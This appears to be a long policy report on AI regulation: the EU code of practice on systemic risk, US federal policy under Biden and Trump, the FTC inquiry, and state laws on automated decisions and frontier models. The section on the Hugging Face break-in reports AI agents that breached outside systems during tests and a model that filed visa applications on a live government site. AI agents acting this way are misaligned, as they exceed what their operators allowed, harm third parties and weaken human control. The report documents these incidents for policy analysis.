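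Some critics were not rights groups. The letter's signatories included The Future Society, a think tank that also works on severe risks from advanced AI. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, had objected to the choice of main risks since the first draft. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* called for letting companies concentrate on more immediate concerns instead of trying to predict the technology years ahead.

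### Fundamental rights in the final text

In the final text, Samwald and colleagues no longer treat risks to fundamental rights as optional, but they rank them below the four main risks. They name five broad types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights. A developer making its first list of possible systemic risks must draw on examples that include discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

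The developer then decides which of the risks on its list meet the act's definition of systemic risk, which covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities. A developer that finds its model no more biased than weaker ones could therefore conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk and take no further action on it. It must still describe to the AI Office how it reached its list.

If the developer decides that discrimination is a systemic risk, it has to test for it, estimate the harm and decide whether the risk is acceptable, as it would for biological weapons. It may use other criteria to decide what is acceptable where capability levels do not suit the risk. For the four main risks, it must always do the assessment and use capability levels. One of the four, harmful manipulation, touches on fundamental rights, since it includes exploiting people on the basis of characteristics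 such as race or sex.

Developers must consider discrimination and privacy, but whether they must also test for them depends on their own judgement. Readers of a short summary of the code can easily miss this. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, a notice for technology lawyers, correctly gives risks to fundamental rights as an example of systemic risk, but not every developer has to assess those risks in full.

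The final text is also closer to the third draft than the change from "optional" suggests. CDT's European office explained in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that even under that draft, developers were supposed to consider foreseeable risks to rights and select those specific to high-impact capabilities. The drafters kept that condition but made the initial consideration of these risks firmer, and it now leaves a record that the AI Office can question.

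### The meaning of "specific to"

The AI Office noted in the second draft that the concept of systemic risk must mean the same thing for every developer, including those that do not sign the code. The dispute is therefore about the law as well as the code.

The drafters relied on the opening of the act's definition, under which a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. They took this to mean that the risk must come from what sets the leading models apart, so discrimination, which is also common in simple models, will often not qualify. In a statement accompanying the final text, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs called this requirement the core of the definition and urged the Commission to announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks that meet it.

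The act's lead negotiators, from the Parliament and Spain's Council presidency, disagreed and wrote to the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, in March 2025. According to Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, they argued that a systemic risk can also arise simply because very many people use a model. Civil society groups took the same view and pointed to Recital 110, which lists bias and privacy violations among its examples of systemic risk.

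The definition's wording favours the drafters on one point, that wide use alone does not make a risk systemic. A risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities and must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or their harmful effects. If wide use were enough, the words about capabilities would be redundant. Critics also cited Article 51, which lets the Commission classify a model because its impact is equivalent to that of the most capable ones. But that article determines which models the rules cover, and a covered model can also pose risks that are not systemic.

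Other parts of the act support the critics. The act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights. Legislators took Recital 110 almost entirely from the Hiroshima code of conduct, the G7's voluntary code for AI developers, and Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues write that this was intentional. A recital cannot override an article, so this one does not make every biased model a systemic risk, but it makes it unlikely that legislators wanted to exclude discrimination as a category. CDT adds that developers must report serious incidents, which under the act include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A developer that had ruled out these risks would still have to report harm it had never looked for.

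If "specific to" is read strictly, so that only the most advanced models can create a systemic risk, some of the four main risks are also doubtful, because older models can write persuasive lies or help with simple cyberattacks too. The drafters avoid this problem by asking whether a model makes an attack significantly easier or more damaging, which is a matter of degree.

Discrimination could also pass a test of degree. CDT cites research on African American English which found that larger models could process the dialect better and still show more prejudice against it. This finding covers one kind of bias and does not show that bias in general grows with capability, but it is a good reason to test an advanced model before concluding that discrimination is not a systemic risk.

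The most convincing reading is that a risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, and that a developer must find out whether discrimination meets this condition. The final text comes fairly close to that, but leaves much of the judgement to the developer, which saves money if it decides that discrimination does not qualify. Only the EU's courts can settle the question. In the SCHUFA case, the judges read Article 22 of the GDPR broadly because a narrow reading would have left a gap in people's protection, and they could reason the same way here.

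### Whether other laws fill the gap

The drafters also accepted that the optional risks were serious, but argued that other rules could deal with them better. According to CDT, they named the AI Act's rules on AI systems, the GDPR, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

CDT's European office found gaps in each of these laws. A company that builds a hiring tool on a frontier model has to check its own data for bias, but may be unable to remove bias that comes from the model. Under the third draft, the model's developer had to document its measures for detecting bias but did not have to share that information with companies that built on the model. Many other products that use the same model are not high-risk systems, so their makers would not have to check for bias.

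The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act contains no duty to assess risks to fundamental rights. The GDPR applies to personal data in AI models, but regulators were still working out how it applied.

In its response to the third draft, the Ada Lovelace Institute compared general-purpose models to car engines. Regulators set safety standards for an engine instead of certifying every car that contains it. The comparison works well for bias that a model learned from its training data, and less well for discrimination that depends on how an employer uses a tool built on it. The model's developer cannot see who applied for a job, what the job required or whom the employer rejected. The drafters were right that some checks belong with the employer or the maker of the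 tool, but that is no reason to skip checks on the model.

### Enforcement starts with the models

The duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model, order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and let it respond before imposing a fine, so enforcement is likely to begin with requests for information rather than fines.

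In their July 2025 statement, the chairs doubted that the AI Office was ready for this work. They wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people and warned that nobody there was assigned to track new developments at the frontier. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but expected hundreds of models to exceed the computation threshold within a few years. If the Commission keeps this threshold, the AI Office could have to monitor many models that are no longer near the frontier.

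Under the act as adopted, most duties on high-risk systems would have started on the same day as the Commission's new powers. The amending law of July 2026, part of a package known as the digital omnibus, postponed the duties on high-risk systems. Those for uses such as hiring, credit and benefits now begin on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than originally planned. Those for AI inside products such as toys and lifts begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned.

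The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 mainly because companies did not yet have the technical standards that were supposed to show them how to comply. European standards bodies had missed their deadline, while the drafters of the code had needed only about nine months. Some governments had also failed to appoint the authorities that would supervise high-risk systems. In July 2025, dozens of European companies had asked for a two-year pause in the rules for both models and high-risk systems. The Commission kept to the timetable for models, for which it had a finished code, and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, for which companies still lacked guidance.

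More than 100 civil society groups and trade unions opposed the wider package, which also included changes to the GDPR, calling it a historic rollback of digital rights. The delay may also have lasting effects, because the act generally covers a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin only if its provider later changes the design significantly. A company that starts selling a biased hiring tool in mid-2027 could therefore avoid the duties for years, unless a public authority uses the tool.

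The delay also weakens the drafters' practical argument. In March 2025 they expected the rules on AI systems to deal with much of the discrimination they were taking off the main list. They could not have known that eight months later the Commission would propose postponing those rules. Until December 2027, a developer can decide that discrimination is not a systemic risk, and the company that builds a hiring tool on its model has no duty under the AI Act to check for bias. A rejected applicant can still rely on ordinary discrimination law and Article 22, but mostly after the decision, and only if she suspects that something went wrong.

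Legislators acted sooner on some of the harms that the third draft had made optional. The July 2026 law also introduces bans covering AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material. These bans apply from 2 December 2026, a year before the first of the postponed duties.

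## The US federal government: civil rights, reporting thresholds and reversal

The EU wrote its rules on powerful models into a statute, so postponing any of them requires another statute. In the United States, President Joe Biden used an executive order, an instruction to federal agencies that any later president can revoke. His order of October 2023 covered both discrimination and catastrophic risk. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Federal officials then kept testing, as a matter of national security, whether models could help people develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks, but dropped most of the work on discrimination.

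### The Blueprint and the four agencies

The White House's science office published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights on 4 October 2022, eight weeks before ChatGPT's release. Akin Gump's *White House Reveals Long-Anticipated 'AI Bill of Rights'* (2022) describes the Blueprint as covering automated systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources. Its five principles are that people should have systems that work safely, protection from discrimination, control over their data, an explanation when software affects them, and a human who can reconsider the outcome. EPIC's *White House Releases Long-Awaited “AI Bill of Rights” Document* (2022) quotes a passage that also calls on developers to guard against data that stand in for demographic features, the worry behind "digital redlining" in 2014.

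Most of the protections in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* would have been useful to an American in the position of OQ, the woman refused a loan by a German lender, if they had been enforceable. But the Blueprint carries a disclaimer that it is "non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy", so even federal agencies did not have to follow it.

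On 25 April 2023, a month after the pause letter, four agencies with enforcement powers announced jointly that existing law applied to automated systems and that they would enforce it. They were the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the FTC. They cited actions they had already taken. The CFPB had told lenders that using a complicated algorithm did not excuse them from explaining a refusal, and the FTC had made companies destroy algorithms trained on data they should not have collected. So when Altman called for AI licensing before a Senate subcommittee three weeks later, the federal government already had an AI agenda focused on decisions about individuals.

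### Reporting above 10^26 operations

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, voluntarily promised Biden that they would test models before release for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and would support research on bias and privacy. Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit.

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines a "dual-use foundation model" as one with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data, that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A model qualifies even if its developer has added safeguards. The definition's examples are making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical,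 biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. These closely match the dangers in *Frontier AI Regulation*, which had come out that July.

The Commerce Department was to work out which models and computing clusters had to be reported. Until it did, these thresholds applied:

- 10^26 operations in training, for any model
- 10^23 operations, for a model trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA or proteins
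- a capacity of 10^20 operations per second, for a cluster of closely connected machines in one data centre

The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one, presumably because a model that specialises in proteins or genomes could help someone make a pathogen even if it were much smaller than a chatbot. The threshold was low enough to cover existing kinds of model. ESM3, a protein model from 2024, took about 10^24 operations to train, according to its developer.

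A cluster exactly at the limit, running at its theoretical maximum, would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days and reach the biological threshold in under 17 minutes. Real training runs are well below the maximum speed, so the larger run would take more like a month. By registering the clusters, officials could find out who was able to train such a model before anyone had done it.

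Companies had to report what models they were training or planned to train, who possessed the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how they protected the weights from theft. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote guidance on testing, this second requirement covered only tests a company had already done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over events, and self-replication.

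The order was much milder than the licensing Altman had asked for. It did not require anyone to get permission before training or releasing a model, and it did not oblige a company to withhold a model that tested badly.

Biden had no AI statute, so he used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government direct industry for national defence and make companies answer questions about their production. Wilfully refusing to answer is a crime. Critics thought it was a stretch to apply it to commercial chatbots. The Commerce Department began collecting reports in early 2024. That September it proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it did not finalise the rule before Biden left office.

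### "Shall" and "is encouraged to"

Biden's executive order had separate sections on discrimination and privacy, but they mostly required officials to write guidance, hold meetings or send him reports. One reason is that the order's definition of "agency" excludes independent regulators, which presidents had traditionally not commanded. Two of the four agencies that had promised enforcement in April, the CFPB and the FTC, are independent, so Biden could only encourage them to act. In one sentence on tenant-screening software, for example, the housing secretary "shall" issue guidance, while the director of the CFPB "is encouraged to".

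| Subject | Who received the task | What the order called for | Effect on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models and clusters above the thresholds | Commerce Department | Compulsory reports under the Defense Production Act | A binding duty to disclose |
| Foreigners who train large models on American cloud services | Commerce Department | A proposed rule requiring cloud companies to report them | Binding only after a final rule |
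| Hiring | Labor Department | Guidance for federal contractors on discrimination | Advice on existing law |
| Credit | CFPB and the Federal Housing Finance Agency | Encouragement to consider making lenders check their models for bias | None unless the regulators acted |
| Public benefits | Health and agriculture departments | A plan and guidance for states, including appeals to a human | Little direct effect |
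| The government's own use of AI | Office of Management and Budget | Minimum practices, including checks for discrimination and human review of adverse decisions | Binding on agencies, and indirectly on their suppliers |
| Privacy | Office of Management and Budget, NIST, National Science Foundation | A review of data that agencies buy from brokers, technical guidelines, research funding | Almost none |

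*Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, classifies the order as applying primarily to government. The reporting duty was the main exception, so the new binding obligations on companies concerned catastrophic risk, even though most of the order covered other subjects.

The table understates the civil-rights part. A lender that discriminated could already be sued under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, while no law required a developer to tell the government that its model could help make a weapon until Biden imposed that duty. The rules on the government's own AI also mattered to people who apply for benefits or deal with the police, and they gave some of the Blueprint's principles force for the first time.

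Vice-President Kamala Harris defended keeping the two subjects together in a speech in London on 1 November, the first day of the Bletchley summit. She asked whether it was not existential for an old man to lose his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm. At the same time, the administration announced a US AI Safety Institute inside NIST. Like its British counterpart, the institute could not compel companies to hand over their models, but in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test theirs before and after release.

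### Revocation and a new name

The notes to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* record the revocation of Biden's order. Three days after the revocation, according to the Federal Register (2025), Trump told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the order and to undo whatever conflicted with his policy of American dominance in AI. The reporting thresholds had lasted less than 15 months and ended without a vote in Congress.

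On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said that regulation had been used under the guise of national security to hold back innovators, but he still gave the centre national security tasks. It would test for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and chemical weapons, and examine foreign models for hidden access and malign influence. It would also continue to make voluntary agreements with companies. Lutnick's examples covered two of the three dangers in Biden's definition and left out the evasion of human control.

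Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 continued this approach. He wanted the centre to assess frontier models for national security risks, and laboratories with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. He also told NIST to remove diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI risk management framework.

By October 2026 the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because Trump had ordered the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of AI. The new name appears in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The centre began as an institute that the Biden-Harris administration set up alongside an order on civil rights, but it wrote these voluntary guidelines with an intelligence agency, the National Security Agency,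 and with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian networks.

### What became of the civil-rights work

The laws remained in force. A lender still may not discriminate by race, and a rejected borrower still has a right to know the reasons. The administration changed how federal officials enforce these laws and how much help they give in applying them to software.

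The EEOC took its AI guidance off its website within days of the change of government. In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, which compare outcomes between groups. These cases matter most for algorithms, because a credit model has no discriminatory intent to prove. In November 2025 the CFPB proposed dropping the disparate-impact test from its rules on equal credit.

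More of the civil rights protections remained in place for the government's own use of AI. Revised guidance from the Office of Management and Budget in April 2025 dropped the emphasis on equity but still required agencies to test AI that seriously affects people's rights, maintain human oversight, and offer a way to appeal. A veteran denied a benefit by an algorithm therefore kept more protection under federal AI policy than a job applicant rejected by a private company.

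The change is clearest at the Justice Department. Biden had told the head of its Civil Rights Division to convene federal civil-rights offices on algorithmic discrimination. In October 2026 the department set up a Super Intelligence Task Force. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists its six tasks, none of which mentions civil rights. They include coordinating prosecutions, preventing misuse and advising on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". The task force also took over an earlier body that the department had created to challenge state AI laws.

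Extinction warnings do not explain this well, because Trump's officials cut the compute thresholds in the same week as the work on discrimination. They cut the discrimination work as part of a wider campaign against diversity programmes and disparate-impact law. Testing for weapons did better because it also served aims they shared, such as keeping ahead of China.

### The Hugging Face break-in

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a model-hosting company. They were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. METR, an independent research group, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) quotes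 Altman as still considering the attack, in September, the most serious case of unexpected behaviour OpenAI had seen.

Nobody died, and the attack fell far short of the catastrophes in Biden's definition. But it gave officials an actual case, with a victim and a date, whereas in 2023 they had mostly had forecasts of loss of control. Anthropic then disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its models had unexpectedly visited federal agencies' websites, without breaching the agencies' systems.

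The official reaction took about two months to become public. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the break-in, as Axios reported in "OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach". Hawley had been the senior Republican at the May 2023 hearing, and later that year he and Blumenthal had proposed licences for advanced AI. The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others, an investigation that began in the summer, according to CBS News' "FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks".

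Trump was calling warnings about AI a hoax, but CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* cites a poll in which eight in ten American adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The break-in explains only part of the pressure on him, because Amodei had publicly called for a slower pace on 12 September and OpenAI had paused some of its own training. But the break-in gave sceptical officials a reason to act even if they did not believe AI could cause human extinction.

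### A "morally" binding accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Independent auditors would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. The companies would also try to ensure that their systems do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (accord quoted in Hindustan Times: *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*). When asked whether the accord was binding, Trump said it was "morally" so.

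These promises closely follow the summer's incidents. The companies' 2023 promises to Biden included research on bias and privacy, whereas the commitments the White House publicised in 2026 are about what models do to computer systems.

On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Four officials lead it: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief; and Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office. The group has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

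Soon afterward, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load, as Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The task force told developers to report such incidents immediately. It called this a national security duty but, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, specified no penalty for failing to report. Clayton later said the task force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026).

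At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the group adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. It discussed no new laws or rules, but commissioned a report on three kinds of risk. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) lists them as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Biden's order, which Trump's administration had revoked 21 months earlier, gave nearly the same three examples: weapons, cyberattacks and control.

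Biden's order required companies to report large training runs before anything had gone wrong, and a statute backed the requirement. The task force instead seeks reports of failures after they happen and relies on political pressure. Its approach suits incidents like the one at Hugging Face much better than a case where the first incident kills many people.

On 3 December officials and the six companies agreed on deadlines. The companies are to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They "will aim" to have independent board committees review compliance by the same date. The auditors will start work without a common legal standard, and the accord gives the government no way to punish a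 company that does not comply.

The day before, the ONCD, NSA and CISA had announced that American developers' latest discoveries affected some of the cryptography now in use. The companies had told the agencies about the discoveries. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the agencies saw no immediate, widespread threat but wanted faster upgrades.

### How far the FTC's powers reach

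The FTC is the body with legal powers in this affair. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each on 14 October, and that on 26 October it required Anthropic executives to testify. By early November the FTC had announced no formal action against either company.

ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the FTC's inquiry concerns unfair or deceptive acts. A deceptive act is a claim or omission likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency has asked for marketing materials as well as records of incidents and safeguards, so it may be comparing what the companies promised with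 what they did. If a company had falsely told customers that it tested models in secure isolation, the agency could have a case even if little damage resulted. The same reasoning could give the accord some force. The FTC has long sued companies that break their own privacy policies, and a signatory that falsely claimed to follow the accord could be sued too.

Unfairness is harder to show. By statute, the act must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the act's benefits. The closest precedents are about data security. In 2015, in a case against the Wyndham hotel group, a federal appeals court accepted that weak security can be an unfair practice. Hackers in that case had stolen the data of Wyndham's own guests, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company, Hugging Face. The FTC would therefore have to show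 injury to Hugging Face's users or treat Hugging Face itself as a consumer, as it has sometimes done with small businesses.

The word "likely" lets the agency act before anyone is hurt, which suits cases such as an insecure database. Arguments about catastrophic risk usually concern a small chance of an enormous disaster, which is hard to describe as likely.

The FTC also generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act. It obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Such orders regularly require outside assessments, so a settlement could turn the accord's promise of auditors into a legal duty for OpenAI or Anthropic. The order would have to be precise, because in 2018 another appeals court struck down an FTC order against the medical laboratory LabMD that required reasonable security without specifying what that meant. Few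 people outside the AI companies could specify how to contain a swarm of agents. Anthropic told prospective investors that the inquiry might lead to costs and changes to the design of its models, according to Infobae.

The FTC could not act against a developer that made no false claims and harmed no consumer, even if that developer was training a model that could help make a pathogen. Biden's reporting duty had covered such a developer. The FTC cannot require a licence or set a compute threshold, and a consumer-protection case would not address the model's other dangers.

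Ferguson said in September that the records showed the systems following instructions, not acting on their own, and that companies must answer for the harm. Clayton has likewise said that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. This framing, which suits Ferguson's agency, treats loss of control as a product defect for which the seller is responsible. Yet the guidelines from NIST and the two security agencies define a control incident by its "uninstructed" actions, so the government described the same events in two different ways within weeks. A company can be liable under either description, but the remedy is clearer instructions under the first and better containment under the second.

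Ferguson's position is a further complication. In 2023, Biden could only encourage the FTC to look at AI. In 2026, Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, helps lead a presidential task force whose purpose includes keeping America ahead and which negotiates with the companies he is investigating.

The FTC is also still working on data and automated decisions. On 28 October, two days after demanding testimony from Anthropic, it ordered nine airline, ride-share, food-delivery and retail companies to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay. National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* reports that the orders also cover which jobs an app offers a driver and which it hides. They cover 24 kinds of personal information, including a worker's reactions to earlier offers, and the companies must answer within 45 days. The study addresses the same subject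 as Podesta's 2014 review, but it focuses on opaque prices and pay, whereas the review focused on discrimination.

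## US states: separate laws for automated decisions and catastrophic risk

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, but no president can repeal a state law. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, put the number of state AI laws at one in 2016 and more than 131 by 2024. Biden's order covered both discrimination and catastrophic risk, but state legislators wrote separate laws for each. By July 2026, three states had laws on catastrophic risk, and Colorado had repealed the country's most ambitious law on discrimination by AI before it took effect.

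### Colorado's first AI act

In May 2024, Colorado legislators passed Senate Bill 24-205, which resembled the EU's rules on high-risk systems. It covered AI that played a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, health care and similar matters. Developers and businesses using these systems would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differences in how a system treats or affects protected groups. Businesses using the systems would also have had to run a risk-management programme, assess each system's impact every year and report any discrimination they discovered to the attorney general. These duties would have applied before anyone complained, an approach Wyden had tried and failed to get through Congress.

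Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the bill but asked legislators to revise it. In a letter to them, he objected that discrimination law generally prohibits intentional conduct, whereas this act regulated results regardless of intent. CFO Dive reported that he and other state officials also worried about innovation and competition. Businesses criticised the risk-management and assessment duties, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*. In August 2025, legislators postponed the act's start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026 because they could not agree on a revision.

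In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block Colorado's AI act, arguing in part that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague. On 27 April a federal court temporarily barred enforcement (Scace 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The attorney general, Phil Weiser, confirmed he would not enforce the act that summer (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). Legislators introduced a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 1 May, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May. By then, no court had decided whether the original act was constitutional.

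### What Colorado cut

The new law contains no duty of reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, no risk-management programme and no impact assessment. What remains in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) is mostly a set of rights to information and review, which take effect on 1 January 2027:

- Before using software that will materially influence a decision about someone, a company must notify them.
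- If the decision goes against them, the company has 30 days to describe it in plain language, explain what part the software played, and tell them how to find out which kinds of personal data it used.
- On request, it must let them correct false data and have a human reconsider the decision.

Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Colorado's law also covers decisions that a human makes with significant help from software. A company must offer human review, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must consider the primary evidence, have the authority to override the decision, and not simply default to the software's output.

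A Colorado borrower in OQ's position could have a false entry corrected but could not demand a correction of the score itself. The lender could withhold trade secrets if it told her it was doing so. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation first. Legislators gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take less than half of one employee's time.

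Discrimination remains illegal in Colorado whether or not a company uses software. The new law also makes it harder for developers and their customers to escape liability, because it voids contract clauses that would make one company pay for another's discrimination. But a victim has to suspect discrimination before she can sue, and a notice about her own refusal does not show how the software treated other people. The 2024 act would have required companies to look for patterns of discrimination themselves.

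### California's privacy agency and the ban on firing by AI

California regulated automated decisions mainly through its privacy agency, which voters created in 2020. The agency could write rules under the existing privacy law without a new bill, and it completed them in September 2025. Businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. They must notify people beforehand, explain on request how the technology was involved, and let people opt out or, in many cases, offer an appeal to a human instead.

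The agency narrowed its rules after objections from businesses and Governor Gavin Newsom. The final version covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. An employer whose managers actually weigh a software ranking against other evidence therefore falls outside the rules, although Colorado's law would cover that employer.

In October 2025 Newsom vetoed a bill restricting employers' use of software to discipline and fire workers, because he thought its notice requirements were too broad. In September 2026 California banned employers from relying solely on AI to decide to fire someone. Before the Bletchley summit, British unions had complained about workers being fired by algorithm.

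### Why Newsom vetoed SB 1047

California's legislature passed its first bill on catastrophic risk, SB 1047 by state senator Scott Wiener, in August 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely and hire outside auditors every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The bill defined critical harm as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or crimes that a model committed with little human oversight. For the most serious violations, the attorney general could have sought penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the training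 computation, and up to 30 percent for repeat violations.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic, after winning some changes, thought its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. This objection used the older approach of regulating AI by its uses to argue against a law on catastrophic risk. But he agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, and he asked a group of experts to advise on rules for frontier models.

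### Fifty people or a billion dollars

The experts reported in June 2025, and Newsom signed a successor bill, SB 53, exactly one year after the veto. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) traces key elements of the law to the experts' report. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* lists the bill's sponsors as the advocacy groups Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action.

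SB 53 still applies only to the largest models, so Newsom's 2024 objections would apply to it almost as well. The legislators conceded in their findings, which appear in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), that smaller companies' models might also pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and might then require another law. The duties changed much more than the coverage. Under SB 53, a developer must publish how it handles catastrophic risk and follow what it published, but it may release a model that the state considers dangerous.

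New York and Illinois largely copied this design, including the definition of catastrophic risk. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

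This definition covers events far smaller than extinction, but it excludes discrimination on any scale. If a biased hiring tool rejected a million qualified people, it would have killed no one and damaged no property, and the rejections would be a million separate decisions rather than one incident. Discrimination could arguably fall under the EU's definition of systemic risk, which includes harm to fundamental rights, but not under these American definitions.

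All three states cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they test for dangerous capabilities, decide whether to release a model and protect its weights. They must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. California and Illinois also require summaries of the risks from models used only internally.

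New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally closer to SB 1047. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it, because she thought it would "impose broad compliance obligations" without being specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments replaced much of the text with language from California's law. They also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of what legislators had first passed, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, so a first violation can now cost a developer $1 million and a later one $3 million. The state's financial regulator will write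 the detailed rules and help enforce the act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

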